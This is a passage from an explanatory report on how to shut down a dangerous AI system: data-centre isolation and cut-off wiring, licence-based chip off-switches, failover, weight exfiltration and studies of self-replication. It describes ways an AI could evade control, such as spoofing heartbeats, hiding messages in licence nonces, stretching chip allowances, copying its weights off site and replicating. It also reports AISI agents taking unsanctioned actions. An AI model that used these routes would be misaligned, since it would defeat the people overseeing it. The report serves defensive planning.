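| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | No |

An administrators' console, connected to the hypervisor by its own wiring, controls changes between isolation levels. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation without permission but can never relax it. If it detects an internal error, it restarts into the offline level. The console and the hypervisor also exchange regular signals called heartbeats, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

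The console has seven administrators. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers to favour safety and to withstand a model that has manipulated some of the staff. A model would need five administrators on its side to relax the isolation, and also five to prevent a tightening, because three honest ones are enough to order it. The scheme's main weakness is that too few administrators may be available. If each has an even chance of answering a call within ten minutes, at least three will answer only 77% of the time, so a site would need some of them on duty.

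The levels that involve physical damage are harder to justify. Damaging cables does have one advantage over using a padlock, because a technician persuaded by the model can open a padlock in seconds but may need hours and spare parts to replace a cable. But burning or flooding a data centre endangers people and destroys evidence. Encrypting the drives and destroying the device that holds the key would be a safer way to keep the weights on the site from running again.

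Guillotine's signal path and actuator do well on the independence test. Its sensor does less well, because the program that detects misbehaviour is part of the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that the whole design depends on this detector being trustworthy, and they leave open how it would work. The heartbeats protect against a hypervisor that has crashed or lost its connection, but a hypervisor taken over by the model could keep sending them. Mickens and colleagues would like a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's code is correct. Programmers have produced such proofs for small systems, but with a great deal of work. The console is also a computer, but a button that opened the breakers without going through it would be cheap to add.

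Guillotine is only a design, and it needs processors that nobody sells. Mickens and colleagues accept that it would also make models more expensive to run, so companies would probably adopt it only if the law required or rewarded it. Mickens and colleagues suggest both, along with regular in-person inspections to check that the physical switches still work and that nobody has added or altered hardware.

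### A cut-off made from ordinary parts

Operators could build the most important part of this now, without new chips. A loop of wire would run through each hall, carrying a small current to the undervoltage releases on the last breakers before the racks, to cut-off switches on the rack batteries, and to relays on the outside network links. Pressing a button anywhere on the loop would interrupt the current, and the breakers, switches and relays would all open. To restore the current, someone would have to turn a key at a panel in the building. A meter on each feed, with its own display and no network connection, would show whether the racks had lost power.

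This would pass the test for the signal path, the actuator and its power. Running one loop per hall would limit the damage from a false stop, and the three-circuit arrangement would make false stops rarer. The parts are common in factories and would cost far less than a rack of accelerators.

Operators can choose whether to let a monitoring program interrupt the loop. Doing so would save time at night, when nobody is near the button, and it couldn't help an AI system stay on, because no program could restore the current. But an attacker who got into the monitoring program could cut power to the hall at any time, or threaten to. Operators with many customers would probably let only people interrupt the loop and accept the delay.

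Engineers also know how to demonstrate that a simple cut-off works. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says the company wants to support each major training run with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about its risks like those used in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. An operator could document a cut-off's wiring and test results to nuclear standards today, and most of that evidence would still be valid for the next model, because a breaker doesn't become more complex when the model improves. Evidence about the sensor and the decision would become outdated sooner, since a more capable model may be better at hiding what it is doing and at talking people out of pressing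 the button.

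## Can an off-switch be built into the chips?

Engineers could probably build an off-switch into AI chips, but nobody has made one yet. Under the main proposals, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, a short digital message that soon expires. People would stop the chip by not sending a new licence, and the electricity would stay on.

Mark Nitzberg described the simplest version to Hall. Every data centre chip would need a keep-alive signal from the authorities each minute, and would stop if none arrived. An undervoltage release works on the same principle. The design doesn't rely on an "off" command because, as Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, nobody can reliably send one to a chip that someone has shielded and taken off the internet in an unknown place. An attacker who blocked the keep-alive signal would only make the chip stop sooner.

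### How an expiring licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. It relies on digital signatures. A regulator signs each licence with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The steps are:

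1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, perhaps with its location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a licence for that chip, with a serial number and a permitted amount of use, and signs it.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and the serial number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the permitted amount to a meter.
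5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more computing.

Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. At 2 billion cycles a second, this lasts:

10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or just under six days

If the regulator stops renewing licences just after a chip has started a new one, the chip runs for another six days. For a chip in constant use, the longest possible delay is therefore the full licence period, and the average delay is half of that.

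| Licence period | Longest delay after a refusal | Average delay | Licences per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | About 526,000 |
| One day | 24 hours | 12 hours | 365 |
| Six days | 6 days | 3 days | 61 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 12 |

Short licences stop a system faster but make the chips depend on a constant connection to the regulator. If the regulator had an outage like Facebook's in 2021, every chip with a one-minute licence would stop for about six hours. Chips with day-long licences would keep working through the outage if the owner always renewed at least six hours early.

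Owners could also lengthen the delay by saving up licences. Four unused six-day licences would give a chip another 24 days. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The chip must record used licences in memory that nobody can rewrite, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this kind. If each licence uses up one bit and a chip has 100, the licences would have to last about 18 days each to cover five years. To get round this limit, Petrie suggests that the chip send the regulator a new random number each time and accept only a licence signed for that number.

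The firmware design is attractive because it could be ready quickly. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and perhaps a year until deployment, including on chips already sold if their owners installed the update. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that its H100 accelerator already has most of the necessary security features. But the design is vulnerable to physical attack, and a single flawed version of the signed firmware could allow the off-switch to be bypassed on every chip that still accepts that version.

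### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from firmware into the accelerator's circuits. It scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. One block might do some of the addition, and another might send packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. Each block has an allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the operation fails, and the chip produces wrong results or none at all.

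To get a licence, a block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to whoever authorises the chip's use, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce, and the controller passes the licences back. Each block then checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its wiring and, if it is valid, increases its allowance. A copied licence is useless because the block's next nonce will be different. With 128-bit nonces, a repeat is extremely unlikely even after trillions of licences.

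Nothing outside the blocks has to be trustworthy. The software that carries the messages can lose or alter them, but it can't make a valid licence without the private key. This is the design's main merit for an AI emergency, because even a system that controlled every server on the site could not license its own chips, though it could stop them.

The blocks would take up little room. Petrie puts each at under 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking the signature, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In the review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, considers this budget tight once designers add protection against eavesdropping and deliberately induced faults. But even blocks four times the size would use only 2% of the transistors, so space is probably not the main obstacle.

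Starting the allowance at zero also means that, after a power cut, the chips couldn't resume work until they received new licences. The authoriser could in effect lock out a whole site from another city by withholding them. The drawback is that the site would also have to wait for licences after any ordinary power failure.

Because the allowance counts operations rather than time, a chip that works at a tenth of its normal rate can make a day's allowance last ten days, and an idle chip keeps its allowance for as long as it has power. At a site with 1,000 chips, each with a day's allowance, a system that used ten at a time could keep going for 100 days after the authoriser refused to renew. This weakness matters little for stopping a smuggler who wants to train a large model, but a good deal for stopping an agent that needs only a few chips. Designers could address it by making the allowance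 drain with time as well. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which come closer to measuring time.

### The attacks it is meant to resist

Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A national government with its own chip experts is a harder case.

| Attack | Main defence |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A new nonce each time |
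| Using only parts of the chip that no block controls | Several blocks on every path |
| Causing a fault with a laser or a change in voltage, so that a block skips its check | Checks at random times, and detectors that reset the allowance |
| Editing the circuits with a focused beam of ions | Security transistors right beside essential ones, so that a slip damages the chip |
| Reading secret keys from the chip | Storing only public keys there |
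| Planting a flaw during design or manufacture | Audits, and taking apart a sample of finished chips |

An AI system without human helpers can't point an ion beam at its own processor, but it might be able to cause voltage faults. Ansari cites Plundervolt, an attack on the secure compartments in Intel processors, as one of several warnings about relying on this kind of protection. Plundervolt used software to lower the processor's voltage and cause faults, so an off-switch should have voltage limits that software can't change.

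### How much the redundancy is worth

Suppose a chip has 2,000 blocks and an attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each one, independently of the others. The chance of defeating all of them is:

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000019, or about twice in a billion attempts

Petrie therefore argues that chip locking reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the attacker needs to succeed only once. But the result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. If the attacker has a 99.9% chance of defeating each block, the chance of defeating all 2,000 rises to about 14%, and at 99.99% it rises to about 82%.

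It also assumes one attempt at each block. If failed attempts had no consequences, an attacker with a 99% success rate could keep trying, and would need only about 2,020 attempts on average to defeat all 2,000 blocks. The protection therefore depends on failed attempts damaging the chip or resetting the allowance.

Petrie says in the paper's introduction that an attacker has to defeat every block, but says in the section on the design that a majority is enough. With a 99% success rate on each block, an attacker would expect to defeat about 1,980 of the 2,000, so getting a majority would be practically certain. Whether the attacker needs to defeat them all depends on what the last 20 control. If all work has to pass through each of them, a single surviving block can stop the chip. But an accelerator contains many identical cores, and manufacturers already sell chips with a few defective cores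 switched off. If the surviving blocks each control one core, an attacker could switch off those cores and use the rest. To prevent this, designers would have to put enough of the blocks on paths that no work can avoid.

A design flaw shared by every block would invalidate this calculation, because the same trick would work on all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a flaw exists and an attacker finds it, the chance of defeating the chip is at least one in a thousand, about half a million times the figure above. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, some using other forms of cryptography and some using none. A block without cryptography would check 50 bits at a time from a 10,000-bit secret that it shares with the authoriser. An attacker who had seen every monthly licence for five years would know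 about half the secret, and would need roughly a year, at one guess a second, to fake another licence.

An attacker who stole the signing key could issue genuine licences, so they wouldn't have to defeat any blocks. The public key is part of the wiring, so nobody could change it once a chip had left the factory. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, storing the signing keys in tamper-resistant devices, and requiring several parties to sign.

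A rogue AI system would probably find the licensing service easier to attack than the chips. It may not need to steal anything, because most renewals would have to be automatic. A system that hid its behaviour well would keep receiving licences until somebody noticed a problem.

### A guard processor beside the chip

Petrie and three colleagues describe a more flexible approach in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through it. Besides checking licences, the guarantee processor could enforce rules, for example by counting how much computing a training run has used. If someone broke into the enclosure, the guarantee processor could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip by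 blowing tiny fuses. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne also consider adding such hardware to existing accelerators.

Engineers can protect one enclosure more thoroughly than thousands of scattered blocks, but the guarantee processor is then a single point of failure. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

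Other proposals would slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full-chip kill switch too drastic, because not every threat requires a complete halt and other jobs on the same machines would suffer. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That would ruin a stolen chip's value for training. It would work less well as a last resort, because a model that normally writes 100 tokens a second could still write one a second, or 86,400 a day, enough to send many commands.

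| | Firmware licence | Embedded blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In the chip's built-in software | In thousands of circuits across the chip | In a second processor in the same enclosure |
| What could defeat it, apart from a stolen key | One flawed firmware version | A flaw that the blocks share | A flaw in the processor or its enclosure |
| Chips already sold | Possibly, through an update | No | Possibly, by retrofitting |
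| Rules beyond on and off | No | Perhaps in a later version | Yes |

### What exists and what doesn't

Ansari sorted 20 proposed ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies refusing customers, export controls, inspections |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks in software |
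| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Hardware off-switches, on-chip meters, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

As of Ansari's review in April 2026, nobody had fabricated Petrie's embedded blocks or the guarantee processor, or tested them against physical attack. The ratings come from one person's reading of published work, and chip companies may have got further in private. Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a processor, is a partial commercial precedent. It shows that a manufacturer can lock a chip's functions, but not that the lock would resist a determined attacker.

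Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. If the firms started now, the mechanisms would be in wide enough use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The deployment time matters because a licence requirement in new chips doesn't affect old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years and every new chip had an off-switch, total computing power would be about 28 times today's, and the chips now in use would make up less than 4% of it. That might be enough to control the largest training runs, but any of today's accelerators that still worked would run without a licence, and an escaped system would need only a few of them.

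### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, whose chips would matter most, publicly opposes the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says NVIDIA GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the things that depend on them. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, the company argues that built-in controls would be permanent weaknesses that attackers could exploit and would damage trust in American technology, and that software features under the user's control are safer.

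NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to say so. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, denied that one existed and pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The government abandoned the Clipper Chip after security experts and privacy advocates protested.

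The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to people's secrets, while Petrie's blocks need no access to the chip's data and, in their main version, hold no secrets. They also have no "off" command for a hacker to send. A rule could be limited to data centre accelerators, leaving out the chips in scanners and cars.

But NVIDIA is right that this would create a new point of attack. An attacker could permanently disable all the chips that depended on the signing keys by destroying every copy of the keys, or stop those chips within one licence period by blocking renewals. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and having spare routes for delivering licences, such as satellite links or hand-carried drives.

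Isolated sites would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. These random numbers look just like an encrypted message, so an AI system could smuggle out a few pages of encrypted text in their place. The affected blocks would then get no valid licence, which might reveal the substitution, but only after the message had left the site.

### Accidents and abuse

Expiring permissions have caused accidental shutdowns. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of people in Britain and Japan for hours. An AI licensing service could fail similarly, and if many licences expired at once, the power grid would also lose a large load. Staggering the expiry dates would help with that second problem.

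Petrie's main defence against a broken connection is to make licences last for days, so that people have time to restore it. This is sensible, but it means that withholding a licence can't stop a system quickly. A licence short enough for an emergency would expire during a week-long disruption at the licensing office. On a known site, it is probably better to use breakers for a fast stop and licences to prevent a restart.

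Whoever holds the keys could abuse them, for example by switching off the chips of a rival company or a foreign country. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, and calls it political rather than technical. The usual reply is to share control. If seven independent bodies each held a key and a licence needed any five signatures, a thief would have to steal five keys to issue one. No single body could switch the chips off, but any three could do so by refusing to sign. These numbers happen to match those in Guillotine.

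Sharing also affects reliability. If each body is unreachable on 1% of days, independently of the others, at least three would be unreachable at once on about one day in 80 years. If all seven had to sign, renewals would fail on about 25 days a year, compared with three or four if a single body signed alone.

The cryptography for shared signatures is well established, but Ansari classes multiparty control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built such a scheme or settled who should hold the keys and what happens when a signatory doesn't answer. An off-switch could therefore be ready before the arrangement meant to prevent its abuse. The problem is hardest between countries, where such switches might one day help enforce an agreement.

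### What US law is about to require

Congress is close to passing a chip security law, but the law deals with locating chips rather than stopping them. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had put the Chip Security Act into its final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The act began as a separate bill in May 2025, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42 to 0 in its favour. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed this and related measures on 3 December.

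The June version of the bill, in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere illegal. Inspections or a trusted company's statements could be enough. Another option is to time a signal between the chip and a server at a known location. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says this would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and need only a software update.

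NVIDIA seems to agree that tracking is possible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said the company's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA's trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March.

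CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it explicitly forbids kill switches. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's critical *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether to add them. Huizenga's text stops short of a ban, saying only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs new hardware. It also lets the department study ways of preventing unauthorised use and later require "enhanced" mechanisms, which arguably leaves some room for an off-switch.

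Some researchers would go further and combine the two ideas. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would have chips disable themselves if they are moved without authorisation, if they are tampered with or if their licence expires, though it concedes that such firmware isn't meant to be perfectly secure.

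Huizenga's text includes neither proposal and doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so American data centres wouldn't have to add any new way to stop their accelerators. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to American developers, but it was still in committee in September and wouldn't require any change to the chips.

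## Does disconnecting one site stop a system that has copies elsewhere?

No, disconnecting a site stops only the copies running there. How much this matters depends on where the other copies came from. The owner may have set them up so that one site takes over when another fails. Other people may lawfully hold the same weights and run them for their own purposes. Or the system may have copied itself without permission.

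| Kind of copy | Who knows where it is | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned duplicate | The owner | Turning off the automatic takeover, or disconnecting all the owner's sites together |
| Lawful copy held by someone else | The holder, and perhaps the developer | A warning or an order to the holder |
| Unauthorised copy | Possibly nobody | Finding the machine first |

### Failover

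Cloud companies expect to lose a data center occasionally, so they run important services at several sites. A program called a load balancer divides requests among the sites and checks every few seconds that each one is responding. If a site fails several checks in a row, the load balancer sends that site's requests to the others. This is called failover, and customers may notice only a short delay.

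Failover works the same way whether a storm or a government order has shut the site. Suppose a company serves a model from three sites, each running at 60% of its capacity. If someone disconnects one site, the other two rise to 90% and the service continues. If someone then disconnects a second, the last site receives requests equal to 180% of its capacity. It has to delay or refuse almost half of them, but it still runs the model.

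A particular agent can also survive the disconnection of one site. Many agent services save each completed step in a database with a duplicate in another city, so a scheduling program can resume the agent there, perhaps within a minute. If people disconnect the sites one at a time, the agent could keep resuming at another of the company's sites.

Staff should therefore turn off failover first, by marking the model as withdrawn at every site. If this software stop works, they may not need the breakers. If it fails, they have to disconnect every site at about the same time. This is feasible for planned duplicates because the owner pays for the machines and knows where they are. The list of sites also has to include any cloud companies that offer the model from their own buildings. A company could rehearse most of this by phone without disconnecting anything.

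### Copies that other people hold

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and nobody has a complete list of who downloaded them. Developers also license unpublished models to other firms, as in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case.

A second copy of the weights won't necessarily cause the same problem, because the same model with different instructions, tools and stored notes is a different system. Most other holders will be running something harmless. If the trouble came from one agent's instructions, disconnecting that agent may be enough. If it came from a tendency the model acquired in training, every copy may share it, and all the holders need a warning. Most would probably act on the warning, but someone who wanted the dangerous ability would keep the files.

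In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare several plans for stopping or restricting AI development worldwide. They consider it essential to most of these plans to limit the open release of model weights, because a dangerous model may be impossible to control once it has spread.

### How long the weights take to leave

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is then 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits, and fits on a portable drive. Over a network, sending it would take:

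8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The slower rate is typical of a decent home connection, and the faster one is modest for a data centre. These times can be compared with the delays in stopping a system:

| Time until the stop | Amount sent at 10 gigabits a second | Amount sent at 100 megabits a second |
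|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (the limit for OpenAI's Control Room) | 44 GB, or 4% of the model | 0.4 GB |
| 1 hour | 4.5 TB, or four full copies | 45 GB, or 4.5% |
| 2 hours 48 minutes (OpenAI's incident in September 2026) | 12.6 TB, or twelve copies | 126 GB, or 13% |
| 48 hours (a typical fuel reserve after a grid cut) | 216 copies | Two copies |

At the faster rate, a full copy could leave the site before an alarm went off, if the alarm took 15 minutes, as OpenAI's did. At the slower rate, even the September delay would have left plenty of time. Cutting grid power to a site with full fuel tanks would stop it too late at either rate. Once one complete copy is outside, the speed of the original site's link no longer matters, because more copies can be made from the new one.

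Smaller models take much less time to copy off a site. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each is 54 GB, which takes 43 seconds to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and 72 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

### Limits on outgoing data

An operator can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that copying the weights takes much longer than detecting and stopping the transfer. The limit can be a router setting, but a link that physically can't carry more than 100 megabits a second is better because no program can raise its speed.

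Text takes up little data, so such a limit needn't interfere with ordinary work. If a rack produces 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it sends out roughly 35 GB a day. If the operator allows twice that, a misbehaving system could use the other 35 GB a day and would need about 29 days to smuggle out 1 TB.

The defence weakens as the service grows, however. With 100 such racks, the spare allowance is about 3.5 TB a day, enough to send out a full copy every seven hours if a system could use all the racks together. A large service would also have to check that its outgoing data consists of answers to customers. Limits on outgoing data therefore suit a research cluster better than a popular chatbot. They don't help with models whose weights are already public, or stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

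Monitoring outgoing traffic is useful even without limiting it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual transfers leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had begun acting before then.

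### The hardware a copy needs

A site that receives a copy of a model also needs hardware to run it. A terabyte of weights takes up at least 13 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Two ordinary servers with eight of these accelerators each would hold the weights and leave 280 GB for the text being processed. NVIDIA's 2026 accelerators have about 288 GB each, so four are enough, and a rack of 72 could run 18 copies.

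Training takes far more hardware than running a copy. A run that used 50,000 of the same accelerators would fill about 700 racks and draw around 160 MW, as much as a small city. Those accelerators have to exchange results constantly, so they mostly sit together on one site or a few well-connected ones. The site's owner, the utility and anyone with a satellite photograph can find an operation that large. By contrast, four accelerators running one copy draw about 13 kW, which no utility would notice in a commercial building.

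Disconnecting a site is a fairly dependable way to stop a model that is still in training, but it is less dependable once training is finished, because the weights can then run in many other places.

### Can models copy themselves?

Current models can copy themselves in controlled tests with weak defences. AISI has tracked the necessary skills with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench, which covers obtaining a model's weights and computers to run them on, installing the copy and keeping it running. Tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests, on which the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

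The models did best at getting money and computers, and worst at installing a copy and keeping their access to the machine. Keeping access matters most for planning a shutdown, because a copy that soon stops running doesn't need to be disconnected. AISI warned that the tasks are simplified and judged that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Another set of tests, *SOCK* (2025), found a similar overall level of success, with eight models completing 26 of 40 attempted combinations of model and task.

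Scores on separate tasks can overstate a model's ability to copy itself, because copying requires every step to work in sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and start a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models, whose weights Alibaba publishes, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen instead, because they have no access to their own weights.

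| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report the first column of results, and the second follows from their counts. Refusals make a large difference for some models, but they offer weak protection once a model's weights are published, because anyone can then train the refusals away. The rise within each company's models is more striking than any single score. Claude's score rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and the companies have released stronger models since.

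Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the smallest Qwen model in the table spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India without human help after the first instruction. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The total was slightly shorter than OpenAI's September delay. Cutting the power in Canada at the end would have left three copies running.

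But the success rate fell with each successive copy. For the larger Qwen model, it was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each copy, the model would make all three about once in a thousand runs, though it might well get more attempts. The target machines had known flaws and no defenders. Palisade's researchers stressed that real networks often have monitoring and tools to block attacks (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). Nobody was trying to remove the copies either, so the experiment provides little evidence of how long they would last.

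*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study by two Anthropic researchers, focused on cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They got a model with 9 billion weights to run on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

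There are good reasons to be cautious about this forecast. Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objections that the model in control ran elsewhere and that the experiments don't show self-replication. Where the controlling model runs matters for disconnection. If a large model in a data centre controls a swarm of television boxes, cutting off that data centre leaves the boxes without direction, but if each box or small group of boxes runs its own model, disconnecting one site doesn't leave the rest without direction.

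Zhou and Freeman also expect this kind of spread to be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would take a month to become about a thousand. Defenders would have time to act if they noticed the first few copies.

An unauthorised copy may also stay inside the company. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents these companies used internally could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", and might have had a reason to. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. If such agents stay on the company's machines, disconnecting the site stops them. Investigators should therefore compare the jobs running on those machines with the approved jobs before searching elsewhere.

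### Finding the machines

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that any emergency shutdown includes finding the hardware that a rogue system runs on. Among other methods, they suggest tracing its IP address. A victim's logs show the address that contacted it, and public registers show which network company holds that address. The company can match the address and time of contact to a customer. If the customer is a cloud provider, its records should identify the server and the account that pays for it.

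Each step depends on records that still exist and on somebody willing to search them quickly, perhaps in another country. The address may also belong to an innocent person's hijacked computer that only relays messages, and the search then has to start again from there. Barnett and colleagues add that tools for detecting AI-written text, or the hidden marks that some models leave in it, might help identify a system. These would show that a model wrote the text, but not where the model was running.

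A register of accelerators would narrow the search, but it would not help with television boxes. Barnett and colleagues consider tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres ready to use, while chips that prove their own location lack working prototypes. A register shows where a large model could run, but investigators would still have to find out which of those machines was running it.

They describe an optimistic case, in which the system has reached only a few data centres that people can easily find and shut off, and a pessimistic one, with many copies on home computers. They think tracking down a rogue system could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Even good odds for each copy soon multiply into poor odds for all of them. If investigators have a 90% chance of finding any one copy, and there are 20, the chance of finding every one is:

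0.9²⁰ = 0.12, or 12%

People don't have to find every copy at once. If the copies double every three days, their number falls as long as people remove more than half of them in each three-day period. So a site with most of the copies is well worth disconnecting, even when others remain. Slowing the spread also helps. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks by cloud companies, banks and online job sites, repairs to security flaws before an emergency, and campaigns asking the public not to help a rogue system.

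Investigators also have to identify who or what is behind an attack. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. An attack by escaped software calls for other governments' help, but the first evidence of it may look like evidence of an attack by one of those governments, which calls for a different response.

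### RAND's global options

If a system has spread too widely for anyone to find its copies, the remaining options affect everyone. Vermeer's study considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a system that threatened humanity or the survival of the government. Its judgements of the chances of success are mostly discouraging, though it gives no figures.

| Option | Harm to people | Vermeer's assessment |
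|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions | Ruined power grids and communications, possible nuclear war | Highly uncertain, and probably not viable |
| Shutting down internet routing | Loss of services that depend on the internet, including parts of finance and public safety | Possibly feasible, but needs control of companies in many countries |
| Shutting down the internet's address book | Similar, after about a day | More tractable, but a capable AI might do without it |
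| Cutting exchanges and undersea cables | Similar, with some regions isolated | Can't be complete, though it could disrupt most traffic |
| Releasing other AI programs against it | Unintended damage, and perhaps a second loss of control | Relatively more promising, but speculative |

The pulse would come from warheads exploding high above the ground. They would create an electric field of up to 50,000 volts per metre, which could destroy electronics by inducing high voltages in wires. The strongest effects cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

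150 million km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The nuclear detonations would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs to recover between them. They would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

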